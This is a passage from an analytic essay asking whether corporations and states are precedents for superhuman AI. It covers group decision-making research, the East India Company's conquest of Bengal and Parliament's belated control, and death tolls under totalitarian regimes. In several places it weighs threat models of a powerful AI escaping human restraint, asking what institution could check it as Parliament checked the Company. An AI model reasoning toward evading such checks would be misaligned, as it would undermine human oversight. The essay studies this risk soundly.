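A scientific community is barely a group agent. A university or a laboratory can be one, with a budget and a governing body, but physics as a whole has no procedure for setting goals, and nobody can act in its name. It is more like List's strikers than like Microsoft, and is better described as a capability without a single goal. Its discoveries may well exceed what any one physicist could achieve, but they are evidence about what many minds can do together, not about how a powerful agent behaves when its goals conflict with ours.

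## Where groups outperform individuals and where they do not

The second premise of the precedent argument is that institutions outperform any individual human at many tasks. How far this is true depends on whether people can divide the work and whether they can recognise a good answer once somebody has found it.

### Airliners and board games

Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any single Boeing engineer could. The job would take one person several lifetimes, but Boeing can divide it into thousands of pieces. One team can work on the landing gear while another works on the wings, provided they agree early where the gear will attach to the wing and how much load the joint must carry. Genewein and colleagues name such parallel work as one of two main sources of human collective intelligence. The other is specialisation, which lets Boeing staff the landing-gear team with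 people who have spent their careers on landing gear.

Choosing a move in the board game Go is closer to serial work, because a player has to think through a line of play in which each move depends on the reply to the one before. In his Arbital page on corporations, Yudkowsky imagined a company the size of Microsoft trying to beat the world champion at Go in 2010, when no program could yet play at that level. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but Yudkowsky doubted that the other employees could raise its play far above her level, so he expected it to lose.

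He also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played online against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team, called the World, had a day and a half for each move. Four players aged 14 to 19 published recommendations, anyone could argue about them on a bulletin board, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

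The World still played much better than its typical voter could have, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an online electorate in a similar match. Much of the World's strength came from one adviser, 15-year-old Irina Krush, who kept a tree of possible continuations and added the bulletin board's suggestions and refutations to it. People could then examine different branches without repeating each other's work, so part of the work of choosing a move could be done in parallel.

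Choosing between the branches was harder to share. At move 54 another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the voters preferred Krush's suggestion, a pawn sacrifice that lost the game. Bacrot had found the right move, but most of the others could not tell that it was right.

In Kasparov's game against the World, tens of thousands of people, helped by chess computers and several grandmasters, failed to beat the best individual player. But this was only one game, and both the World's help and Kasparov's reading of its bulletin board during play complicate the comparison. His victory therefore doesn't establish that the World played no better than its own best member.

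### When a majority knows better

Voting can make a group more reliable than its members. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, who also described the voting cycles that afflict cabinets, worked out the conditions. Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and that each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The probability that at least 51 of them are right is the sum of the chances of exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101:

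P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The sum is about 98 percent. On average about 61 voters will be right, and the number rarely varies enough to fall below the 51 needed for a majority. Smaller groups gain less. Three such voters reach a correct majority 65 percent of the time, and eleven do so about 75 percent of the time.

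Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. If 51 of 101 voters copy their answer from the same newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60 percent of the time, then the majority is also right only 60 percent of the time, whatever the other 50 answer. The voters must also be better than chance. If each of the 101 voted independently but was right only 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 percent of the time.

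People who work together rarely make independent judgements, because they read the same reports and listen to each other. Iain Couzin, who studies animal groups, and his colleague Kao found that accuracy improved at first as more individuals took part in a decision, but that in very large groups the information everyone shared came to dominate (Government Executive, 2017). An organisation with many members can avoid this problem by letting only a few of them decide. Copies of one AI model might have a worse version of it, since they may all make the same mistake.

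Even when the theorem's conditions hold, a group will not necessarily beat its best member. If one of the 101 voters were right 99 percent of the time, letting her decide alone would be slightly more accurate than taking a vote, but the others would have to know who she was.

### Experiments with small groups

A group of three may outperform one person just because it is more likely to include somebody clever, so a fair experiment compares the group with the best of three people who worked separately. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues made this comparison in 2006 with 760 students at the University of Illinois. The students had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for. They could propose a sum in letters, see the answer in letters, and then guess the code.

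Groups of three, four and five beat the best of an equal number of people working alone. They also solved the problem faster and used more sophisticated equations, according to The Psychologist. Pairs only matched two people working separately, Scientific American reported, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that trios beat the best individuals on arithmetic puzzles written in letters.

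Such puzzles suit groups because once one member finds the solution, she can show it to the others and they can check it. In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how far results like these carry over to other work. They gave 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity, to 1,231 people who worked alone or in groups of three or six. The groups did better than the average individual on 19 of the 20 tasks but beat the best of an equal number of individuals on only 5. They did 60 percent better than the best individual in the most favourable conditions and three times worse in the least favourable.

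The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could verify an answer. By the researchers' measure, this was about four times as important for beating the best individual as whether the task could be divided into parts, although their measure of verifiability combined seven related features. Groups did well at making words from a set of letters, but not at writing and choosing an advertising slogan. Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals* attributes the difference to conflict among members, who had no way to settle which slogan was best.

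Dividing the work may still matter a lot. Six people can split a task only six ways, so the experiment can't measure what Boeing gains from dividing work among thousands of engineers. Boeing's engineers also have the other advantage. They can load a wing in a test rig until it breaks, which settles many arguments about whether the design is strong enough.

Bigger groups are not always better, so Genewein and colleagues set the human standard for superintelligence as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. Adding agents does not guarantee an improvement for AI either. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of AI agents consistently did at least as well as their average member but failed to match their best one.

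### Why groups waste ability

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus "process losses". The potential depends on the task. When people shovel snow, their efforts add up, while a group trying to solve a riddle should do at least as well as its best member, because the others could accept her answer.

Groups fall short of their potential when members get in each other's way, wait for a turn to speak, or slack off because nobody can tell who did what. They also fall short when they ignore the person who is right, as the World Team did at move 54 of its 1999 chess game against Garry Kasparov.

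A group can outperform its best member and still produce less than its members would separately. When Hu and colleagues asked groups to think of ways to categorise foods, the groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But in many earlier brainstorming studies, researchers pooled the ideas of people who had worked alone and removed the duplicates. These people had produced more distinct ideas than a group of the same size that worked together.

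Communication becomes harder as an organisation grows. Six people form 15 pairs who might need to talk, but 600 people form 179,700. Organisations avoid most of those conversations through a hierarchy, in which each manager summarises for the one above. This makes large organisations possible, but details an engineer knows may be lost after being summarised four times.

### Whether groups have a general intelligence

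An institution that is superhuman at one task might be superhuman at many others if groups had something like general intelligence. Individuals seem to have it, in the sense that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues claimed to have found the equivalent in groups. They gave 192 small groups a variety of tasks, such as brainstorming and planning a shopping trip, and found that a single statistical factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in scores.

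*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that the factor also predicted performance on tasks outside the original tests. It had a correlation of 0.52 with success at computer checkers and 0.28 with success at an architectural design task, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The factor was only weakly related to members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members took turns evenly and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, although most people score so high on that test that it may not reliably distinguish between them.

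*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that in later studies Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the collective intelligence factor every time they tried, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. One of the successful studies, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, found the factor even in groups that communicated only by text. Among the independent researchers, Bates and Gupta concluded that members' average IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups, which *High-performing teams* treats as the main rival explanation.

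Rowe and colleagues combined results from 857 groups and found that the collective intelligence factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other tasks, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06 in the few studies that measured it, but older meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28. Rowe and colleagues also judged about 80 percent of the studies too small to detect such effects reliably. Another 2021 meta-analysis, by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others, pooled 22 studies and supported the factor, so Woolley's collaborators and outsiders still disagree.

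Even if the factor exists, it only compares groups with other groups, so a group could rank first among a hundred and still do worse than its smartest member. The evidence also comes from groups of two to six people who worked together for an hour or two, which is a weak basis for attributing general intelligence to a large company like Toyota. For now, it seems safer to judge whether an institution is superhuman one task at a time.

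### A proof by blog comment

The first Polymath project tested whether a large group could solve a problem usually left to one or two exceptional people. In early 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that for any fixed fraction, however small, marking that fraction of the cells on a tic-tac-toe board with enough dimensions will always complete a line. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with tools from another field, and Gowers wanted a more direct argument.

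Gowers asked people to post small and even half-formed ideas instead of working out a complete approach on their own. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The proof later appeared under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath.

A group can search for a proof in parallel, even though each step of the finished proof relies on earlier ones. Several people can try different approaches at once, and others can check any proposed step. Research mathematics combines exceptionally hard problems with unusually reliable ways to recognise a correct answer.

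It is harder to say how much the group added. A handful of people, including Gowers and Terence Tao, did most of the work. Both have won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and nobody knows how long they would have taken on their own. The project is good evidence that open collaboration can work on a hard problem, but not that the group found something its best members would have missed.

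A reader commenting on AISafety.info's article about corporations argued that many ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might imitate a greater one in depth and perhaps even in speed. Polymath is some evidence for the claim about depth. The claim about speed is much less plausible, unless the group builds a machine to do the thinking.

### Company strategy and company computers

Yudkowsky concluded on Arbital that corporations are superhuman only at intellectual work that many people can do in parallel. At other work, he thought they ranged from below an ordinary person to the level of a very able one. He thought corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than their chief executive.

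One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that companies rarely collect what their employees know. A firm could run an internal prediction market, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, but very few do. He suspected this was because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Even a good prediction market works only for questions whose answers will soon be known, and he knew of no comparable way to combine people's judgement about what a company should do.

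Experiments on small groups make it plausible that groups have little advantage over individuals when no member can prove an answer right. A board deciding on a merger is more like a team choosing a slogan than one solving a letter puzzle, because no director can prove to the others that she is right. Similarly, mutual funds run by teams do no better than funds run by one manager, and sometimes do worse.

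But Yudkowsky offered no measurements, and hindsight can easily bias a comparison with the smartest employee. If 100,000 employees flipped coins to answer ten yes-or-no questions about strategy, about a hundred would get all ten right by chance and look wiser than the company. For a fair comparison, the smartest employee would have to be identified beforehand, and a company that could reliably do that could also take her advice.

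*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates organisations much more highly and counts their computers as part of them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, had objected that organisations are less versatile than people and that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post answers that an oil company's inability to compose music is irrelevant to its goals, and that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers. They can raise money, buy more computing power and pay for AI research, so they are already working to increase their own intelligence.

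Yudkowsky, by contrast, saw little interest among corporations in improving how they think. Most of their thinking happens in employees' brains, which a company can't redesign, and he observed that attempts to improve it by other means tend to end in bureaucracy. The two views are partly about different kinds of improvement. Genewein and colleagues distinguish redesigning a mind from improving its knowledge, its tools and the division of labour. Humans have relied mainly on the second kind in their recent past, and have become enormously more capable as a result. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Organisations do improve their intelligence in this broader sense, though it has usually taken them years or generations.

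One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that organisations suffer severe diminishing returns as they grow. Another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." With diminishing returns, each addition helps less than the one before, but a company that keeps adding people and machines may still become very powerful.

Counting a company's computers as part of it creates a problem for the precedent argument, however, because the more of a company's ability comes from software, the less people can learn about it from centuries of living with companies that employed clerks. Genewein and colleagues think current AI systems already speed up AI research somewhat, for instance by making programming faster. A company that uses AI to build better AI is a new case, and its future conduct is part of what the precedent was supposed to help predict. The LessWrong post also ends less reassuringly than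 its title suggests, with the argument that if organisations are already superhuman and improving themselves, people should worry about any whose motives are sufficiently unlike human ones.

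## The East India Company, a corporation that ruled a subcontinent

Bowen writes in *The Business of Empire* that no other commercial body has extended its power as far as the English East India Company did. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 to trade with Asia, and by 1833 it ruled 93.7 million people in India. Its history is a hard test of the claim that people have constrained powerful institutions, because Parliament took India away from the Company only a century after the conquest began.

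### From trading posts to territory

The Company had a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, along with powers that people now associate with governments. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces how these powers grew. The founding charter allowed the Company to make laws and punish offenders. From 1661 it could raise its own troops and make peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money.

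For most of its first 150 years, the East India Company traded from small coastal settlements such as Bombay, Madras and Calcutta. British goods sold poorly in Asia, so it paid for textiles mainly in silver. In Bengal, the richest province of the Mughal Empire, it relied on local merchants and bankers for credit and contacts. It also quarrelled with the nawab, the province's ruler, about tax. A decree of 1717 let the Company ship goods duty-free, which most people took to mean exports only. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) describes how Company officials used the duty-free passes for their private business and sold them to other merchants.

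In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj-ud-Daula, demanded that the Company stop selling the passes, demolish its new fortifications and stop sheltering his enemies. When it refused, he captured Calcutta. The Company's council in Madras sent Robert Clive, a clerk who had turned out to be a gifted soldier, to retake the city with help from the Royal Navy. The council also told him to look for allies in Bengal who wanted a different nawab. Clive found Mir Jafar, whom Siraj-ud-Daula had dismissed as army paymaster, and the Jagat Seths, the most powerful bankers in northern India.

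On 23 June 1757, at Plassey, Clive's 3,000 infantry, only a third of them British, defeated an army of perhaps 50,000 that the plotters had divided before the battle began. The Company then made Mir Jafar nawab. It installed four nawabs in eight years and collected land, compensation and presents in the process. In 1764 it defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies at Buxar. In August 1765 the emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which it could then use to buy Indian cloth.

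The revenue also paid for soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 50,000 soldiers and 20 million subjects. By 1806 it had more than 150,000 soldiers, according to The History of London's *The East India Company*. Throughout this period 24 directors ran the Company from one building in London. By 1833 there was one director for about every four million subjects.

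The historian William Dalrymple writes in Open's *The First Predator* that the Company's head office had only 35 permanent employees a hundred years into its history. That was in about 1700, half a century before Plassey. Governing an empire later required many more clerks, and by the early nineteenth century the Company also employed thousands of warehouse workers in London.

### Slow letters and private fortunes

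A letter from London took about five months to reach India, and the reply took another five. News of Plassey reached London in February 1758, nearly eight months after the battle. The delay gave the directors a severe principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests.

The way the Company paid its staff made this worse. Salaries barely covered living expenses, and more than half of the employees posted to Asia died in service. To persuade people to go, the Company let them trade within Asia on their own account. An official in Bengal therefore had good reason to get rich quickly and go home, and he could make far more money by replacing a nawab than by selling cloth. Clive alone made £234,000 from Plassey. Over the next eight years, leading officials took £2.2 million in presents from the nawabs they installed.

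Clive also found a way to profit from the slow post. Before London had heard about the diwani, he wrote to his agents telling them to buy as many Company shares as they could. He then overstated Bengal's value in his letters to the directors, predicting a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. Over the next six years, the Company made only about £4 million in total.

Some of what went wrong can't be blamed on distance. In August 1765 Clive set up a monopoly in salt, betel nut and tobacco for the benefit of about 60 Company officials, although the directors had banned their employees from Bengal's internal trade. The directors found out in 1766 and ordered the officials to stop. Even an order sent at the end of that year should have arrived by the middle of 1767, but the monopoly continued until September 1768. So the officials probably ignored the order for at least a year after receiving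 it.

### Whether the Company or its servants did the conquering

The Company called its employees servants, and historians disagree about how far the servants acted for the Company when they conquered India. Bowen says the Company's leaders in London were always firmly against taking more territory. In 1767 the Company's secretary told the House of Commons, "We don't want conquest and power". *People*, a chapter on the Company's managers (Bowen 2009), adds that London could do little to influence expansion. On this view, the Company's men in India were largely responsible for the conquest.

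In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern argues that the Company was a kind of government long before Plassey, rather than a group of merchants who stumbled into an empire. In a review of the book, Peers (2012) notes that by the late 1680s the Company had put down a rebellion in Bombay, given Madras a mayor and aldermen, and gone to war with both Siam and the nawab of Bengal. In 1689 the directors told their officials in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India". If Stern is right, the Company was more like a small state that grew than a business that became a state, so it would be weaker evidence about what the pursuit of profit does to an ordinary company.

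Srivastava went through the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795. When the directors petitioned Parliament in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but by the early 1770s they spoke only of rights. Srivastava concludes that after the conquest of Bengal they came to see the Company's power as its own property rather than a loan from the Crown. This is good evidence that the directors wanted to keep Bengal once they had it, but not that they had wanted to conquer it, so Bowen could still be right on that point.

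Dalrymple puts the responsibility on the corporation. He calls the conquest a corporate coup and probably "the supreme act of corporate violence in world history". But he also says an "unstable sociopath", Clive, was managing the Company's affairs in India, which makes the conquest sound more like one man's crime. Robins also argues that the conquest was not accidental, because London had long instructed its officials to secure the Company's possessions.

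Mir Kasim, who had replaced Mir Jafar as nawab in 1760, complained that Company agents engaged in private trade were seizing goods for a quarter of their value. Since the agents paid no duty and local merchants did, he abolished internal duties for everybody, which made the Company's duty-free passes worthless. Company officials went to war with him and put Mir Jafar back on the throne. News of Mir Kasim's campaign against private trade reached London early in 1764, after he had lost the throne. The Company's leading director, Laurence Sulivan, took his side and demanded an end to the trade.

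Clive asked the shareholders whether the Company would still exist without Plassey, and in April 1764 they removed Sulivan from power and sent Clive back to run Bengal. They also voted to ban presents, but the council in Calcutta took another £114,000 in presents the next time it installed a nawab.

So the Company's servants started the wars, and the Company kept the winnings and promoted the man who had won the most. The Company could conquer Bengal without anyone in London deciding to. It gave its officials an army, low salaries and permission to make money on the side, and it rarely gave back what they took. Adam Smith, one of its fiercest critics, took much the same view at the time, saying that he meant to censure the system of government and the situation in which it placed the Company's servants, not their characters. An organisation can evidently do great harm that its governing body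 never planned and sometimes forbade.

### The famine of 1770

In 1769 and 1770, four to five years after the Company took over Bengal's revenues, the rains failed and famine struck Bengal and Bihar. Estimates of the death toll range from one million to ten million, partly because nobody had counted the population. The highest estimate comes from assuming that about 30 million people lived in the affected area and that a third of them died. Srivastava puts the number of Bengalis the Company began taxing in 1765 at only ten million.

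The Company's share of the blame is also disputed. Drought caused the harvests to fail, and the nawab's officials, not the Company, still ran Bengal's civil administration. The authorities tried to stop people hoarding and exporting grain, and paid for some imports. But Robins blames incompetence and negligence as well as the weather.

In 1772 Warren Hastings, the Company's new governor of Bengal, reported to the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died in the famine. He also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, and had done so by force. The Company could not have caused the drought, but it chose to go on taxing the survivors as if there had been no famine. Nobody knows how many of the dead would have survived if it had taxed them less harshly. The division of power was dangerous in itself, because the Company took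 the revenue and left the duty of governing to officials who no longer controlled the money.

### How Parliament took control

Parliament had several chances to restrain the Company over the next nine decades, and the people who gained were usually British:

| Year | What Parliament did | Years after Plassey | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Rescued the Company and created a governor-general | 16 | Shareholders and the Treasury |
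| 1784 | Put six commissioners over Indian affairs and forbade schemes of conquest | 27 | Ministers and shareholders |
| 1793 | Made the first breach in the trade monopoly | 36 | Rival British merchants |
| 1795 | Acquitted Warren Hastings after a seven-year trial | 38 | Hastings |
| 1813 | Ended the monopoly of trade with India | 56 | Rival British merchants |
| 1833 | Ended the Company's trading but left it to govern India | 76 | Rival British merchants |
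| 1858 | Transferred the government of India to the Crown | 101 | The British state |

The government first intervened in the Company's affairs because of money. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year in return for keeping the revenues of Bengal. Within three years, corruption, wars and the loss of American tea sales to smugglers had left it unable to pay. Lord North, the prime minister, offered a rescue of £1.5 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act in 1773. The directors said they would rather refuse the money than accept the terms. They had friends in Parliament, and North dropped the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the Company's monopoly alone because it was the main channel through which Indian wealth reached Britain, so the government was regulating a company whose profits it wanted to share.

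Hastings became the first governor-general, and he was hard to remove. In June 1782 Parliament called for his dismissal because it thought he had unlawfully imprisoned an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August, but by October his war against the Maratha Confederacy, a powerful group of Indian states, was going better, and they changed their minds. He also found ways around instructions. The directors had told him to stay out of disputes between "Country Powers", meaning Indian states. In June 1784 he justified interfering in Delhi by arguing that the Mughal emperor did not count as one, because his power was too fragile to last.

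William Pitt's India Act, passed later that year, gave the government a direct say in how the Company ran India. The conquests continued, and the largest were still to come. The Company defeated the southern state of Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas in 1818, and it took territory from Burma in the 1820s. The population of British India was just over 40 million in 1815 by one estimate, and more than twice that in 1833 by another. After 1784, ministers shared responsibility for this expansion because they had the power to direct it. The act did more for investors, since it removed the threat that Parliament would take over the board. The Company's shares, which had fallen from £276 to £122 since 1768, began to recover.

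Hastings returned to Britain in 1785. The politician Edmund Burke, once a supporter of the Company, persuaded the House of Commons to impeach him for abuses in India, and his trial in the House of Lords opened in February 1788. Tickets sold for as much as £50, but many people had lost interest by the time the Lords acquitted him in 1795. The trial spread the news of what the Company had done and made it easier for later governments to impose tighter controls, but nobody was punished and the people of Bengal got nothing back.

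The charter acts of 1813 and 1833 dealt mainly with trade. They reflected a growing belief in free markets and benefited British merchants, who could now compete with the Company. From 1833, Indians were in the odd position of being governed by a company that no longer traded but still paid dividends.

### The rebellion of 1857

The Company's rule collapsed because its own soldiers turned on it. In May 1857 Indian troops mutinied at Meerut, north-east of Delhi. One cause was a rumour that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with beef and pork fat, which would have offended both Hindus and Muslims. Deeper grievances over pay, taxes and the Company's habit of annexing Indian states also contributed. The mutineers marched to Delhi and declared their loyalty to the elderly Mughal emperor. The revolt then spread across much of northern India, where many civilians joined it.

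British forces retook Delhi in September 1857, killed large numbers of its inhabitants and suppressed most of the remaining resistance during 1858. Many British writers have called these events the Indian Mutiny, while many Indians call them the First War of Independence. In August 1858 Parliament passed an act transferring the Company's territories to the Crown, and direct British rule began that November.

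### Why a company with a larger army lost

By 1800 the Company had a larger military force than England, according to Srivastava, yet it never fought Parliament for control of India. It would have been poorly placed to do so, because its soldiers were in India while its directors, shareholders and tea customers were in Britain. It also depended on the Royal Navy, and on Parliament to renew its charter, usually every twenty years. One complaint in Parliament in the early nineteenth century was that only the remoteness of the Company's wealth kept it from endangering the British state.

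The Company's defeat is therefore an example of people subduing a very powerful corporation without going to war with it. But the restraint came from Parliament, a stronger institution on which the Company still depended. Indian rulers had better reasons to restrain the Company, but it overthrew both Siraj-ud-Daula, who tried force, and Mir Kasim, who tried tax reform. Anyone who takes comfort from this case when thinking about AI needs to explain what would play Parliament's role and why it would act sooner.

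The transfer to the Crown put the people whom the Company had ruled under another foreign government, which lasted until 1947. Shareholders did much better, continuing to receive dividends funded by Indian taxes until 1874. The government then bought them out at £200 for every £100 of nominal stock and dissolved the Company.

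## Totalitarian states and mass killing

Parliament could take India from the East India Company because it was the stronger institution. A sovereign state has no comparable institution above it, so states are a harder test of the claim that people have constrained powerful institutions. One reply to Grace is that governments are the fairer comparison because they are more powerful than companies, and the greatest danger from AI should likewise come from the most capable systems. Companies might also have behaved worse if governments had let them, for instance by keeping their own nuclear arsenals.

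According to the reply, it is unclear whether the record of governments supports or weakens the case against AI. Some governments have seized great power and brought disaster on huge numbers of people, but none has ever ruled everybody or shown signs of lasting forever.

The totalitarian states of the twentieth century, which tried to control every part of their subjects' lives, have the worst record of any states. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan puts the number of civilians they killed at over 100 million. He argues that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary for staying in power, and that the rest was meant to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. People resist that kind of change, so the regimes made threats and carried them out on a massive scale. They also imprisoned or murdered people who could not have changed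 even if they had wanted to, such as Jews where the regime demanded "Aryan" ancestry and aristocrats where it demanded working-class parents.

If Caplan is right, these states are an imperfect precedent for the paperclip maximizer. The maximizer would harm people because they are in its way, whereas these states did much of their harm because their goals were about people.

### How many people they killed

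The highest widely used death tolls come from R. J. Rummel, an American political scientist. *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reproduces his ranking of rulers, which attributes over 42 million deaths to Joseph Stalin, nearly 38 million to Mao Zedong, nearly 21 million to Adolf Hitler and over 2 million to Pol Pot, who led Cambodia's Khmer Rouge. Other scholars' figures for Hitler and Stalin are much lower.

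Nazi Germany murdered six million Jews through gassing, mass shootings and deliberate privation, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. The National WWII Museum's *The Holocaust* adds over three million Soviet prisoners of war, nearly two million Poles, more than 250,000 Roma and over 250,000 people with disabilities. That comes to about 11.5 million, close to the historian Timothy Snyder's figure of 11 million noncombatants in *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?*, published by The New York Review of Books. But *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*, an older table from the Holocaust museum, also lists around seven million Soviet civilians, of whom 1.3 million were Jews already included in the six million. Adding the rest brings the total to about 17 million. Much of the disagreement between these totals therefore seems to be about which deaths under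 German occupation count as killings.

The estimates for Stalin differ most. In a 2010 lecture summarized in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Snyder said that the Nazi and Soviet regimes together killed about 17 million noncombatants between 1933 and 1945. Subtracting his 11 million for Germany leaves about six million for the Soviet Union, a seventh of Rummel's figure. Rummel covered the whole of Stalin's rule, but the extra years can hardly explain a gap that large. Snyder relies on Soviet records, which suggest that, outside the war years, the great majority of people who entered the Gulag labour camps left alive. The largest single disaster was probably the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017), a blog's notes on three histories, puts the famine's toll at about 3.9 million out of 31 million people.

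The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed more people than any other in history. Nobody recorded most of the deaths, so demographers estimate how many more people died than would have in normal years. Scholars' estimates range from 15 to 50 million, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. According to ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*, the most credible figures are 35 million, from the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng, and 45 million, from the historian Frank Dikötter. In *Tombstone*, a London Review of Books essay on both men's books, James C. Scott notes that Dikötter's figure is ten million above most experts' estimates but does not find it preposterous. *Accounting for the Great Leap Forward* gives ten million as the current Chinese estimate and objects that higher figures have become accepted through repetition, because a massive death toll has a powerful appeal.

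The Khmer Rouge killed far fewer people but a much larger share of their country's population. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1.5 million to Rummel's figure of over 2 million.

### Rummel's method

Rummel coined the word "democide" for murder by government. He included deaths that a government causes through reckless indifference to human life, so his totals depend heavily on judgements about what rulers knew and intended. *20th Century Democide*, a page on his website, reports that he raised his world total for the century from 174 million to 262 million. He added 38 million when he reclassified Mao's famine as democide, and 50 million more for deaths under colonial rule.

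Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked Rummel's count of over a million victims in communist Yugoslavia and found that it rested largely on hearsay and unscholarly claims, often by highly biased authors. Harff, who also works with global data on mass killing, wrote that Rummel's chosen numbers were almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". She defended him in part, arguing that anyone who compares 190 countries has to rely on other people's expertise and does not need exact counts to find broad patterns. That seems fair, but it excuses random errors better than errors in one direction. Rummel's figures also look more exact than they are. *Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) lists 1,417,000 victims for Mexico, although Rummel admitted that the evidence there was little more than informed guesses.

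The precedent argument needs much less precision than this. Even without Rummel's figures, low estimates of 11 million deaths under Hitler, 6 million under Stalin, 10 million in the Great Leap and 1.5 million under the Khmer Rouge add up to more than 28 million.

### How the Great Leap Forward caused a famine

In 1958, after a decade of modest growth, the Chinese government set out to speed up economic development enormously (*Leaping into Darkness*, Dublin Review of Books, 2014). It organised farming into large people's communes and banned the cultivation of individual plots. According to *Great Chinese Famine*, regional party leaders received production quotas for the communes they controlled, and the state then took the output and distributed it as it chose.

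Officials got in trouble for missing their quotas and looked successful if they exceeded them on paper, so at each level they inflated the reports they sent on toward Beijing. EBSCO describes reports of bountiful harvests from places where villagers had already eaten the seed for the next year's crop. One year the government announced a harvest of 375 million tons of grain when the country had produced only about 200 million.

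The state then took grain based on these reports. Suppose, for simplicity, that it claimed a quarter of the harvest. A quarter of 375 million tons is about 94 million, which is nearly half of a true harvest of 200 million. The villages would keep 106 million tons instead of the 150 million they expected. A tax that looked moderate in Beijing could therefore starve the people who paid it, even if no one in Beijing intended it.

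Some people did tell Mao what was happening. In the summer of 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to him. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against "rightists". After that, any official who reported a poor harvest risked looking like a rightist. In the countryside, party officials beat to death people who were suspected of hoarding grain or who tried to escape to the cities. Wikipedia's *Great Leap Forward* says Mao still blamed bad implementation and the rightists, rather than his policies, after party conferences studied the damage in 1960 and 1962.

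The state took too much grain and failed to send food where people were starving because it had bad information. If the harvest figures had been accurate, even a government that cared only about industry would have had reason to take less, because starving peasants grow less grain.

The beatings and Peng's dismissal resulted from the leadership's goals rather than from bad information. The leadership valued the campaign and its own authority above the lives of the people it governed. An official who killed a villager for hiding a bag of rice could see that the village was hungry, and Peng was punished for supplying information that the government lacked. The leadership's goals also kept it poorly informed. A government that mainly wanted its people to eat would have inspected the granaries and welcomed reports that they were empty.

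Local officials also had some influence. Scott's essay discusses a study of three villages in Anhui, one of the worst-hit provinces. The study is about why the famine effectively wiped out some villages while others limited their losses, even though the policy from Beijing was the same for all of them.

The famine is therefore a mixed precedent for AI. It shows an organisation with badly chosen goals causing deaths on an enormous scale, but incompetence was part of the cause, and a highly capable AI would presumably know how much grain there was. Better information would have prevented some of the famine deaths, but it would not have saved people whom a regime wanted dead. Snyder's essay in Eurozine's *Holocaust* describes how the Nazi and Soviet bureaucracies both turned individual people into killing quotas. The Holocaust depended on railway timetables and population registers, so more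 efficient administrators would have made it worse.

### How the regimes ended or softened

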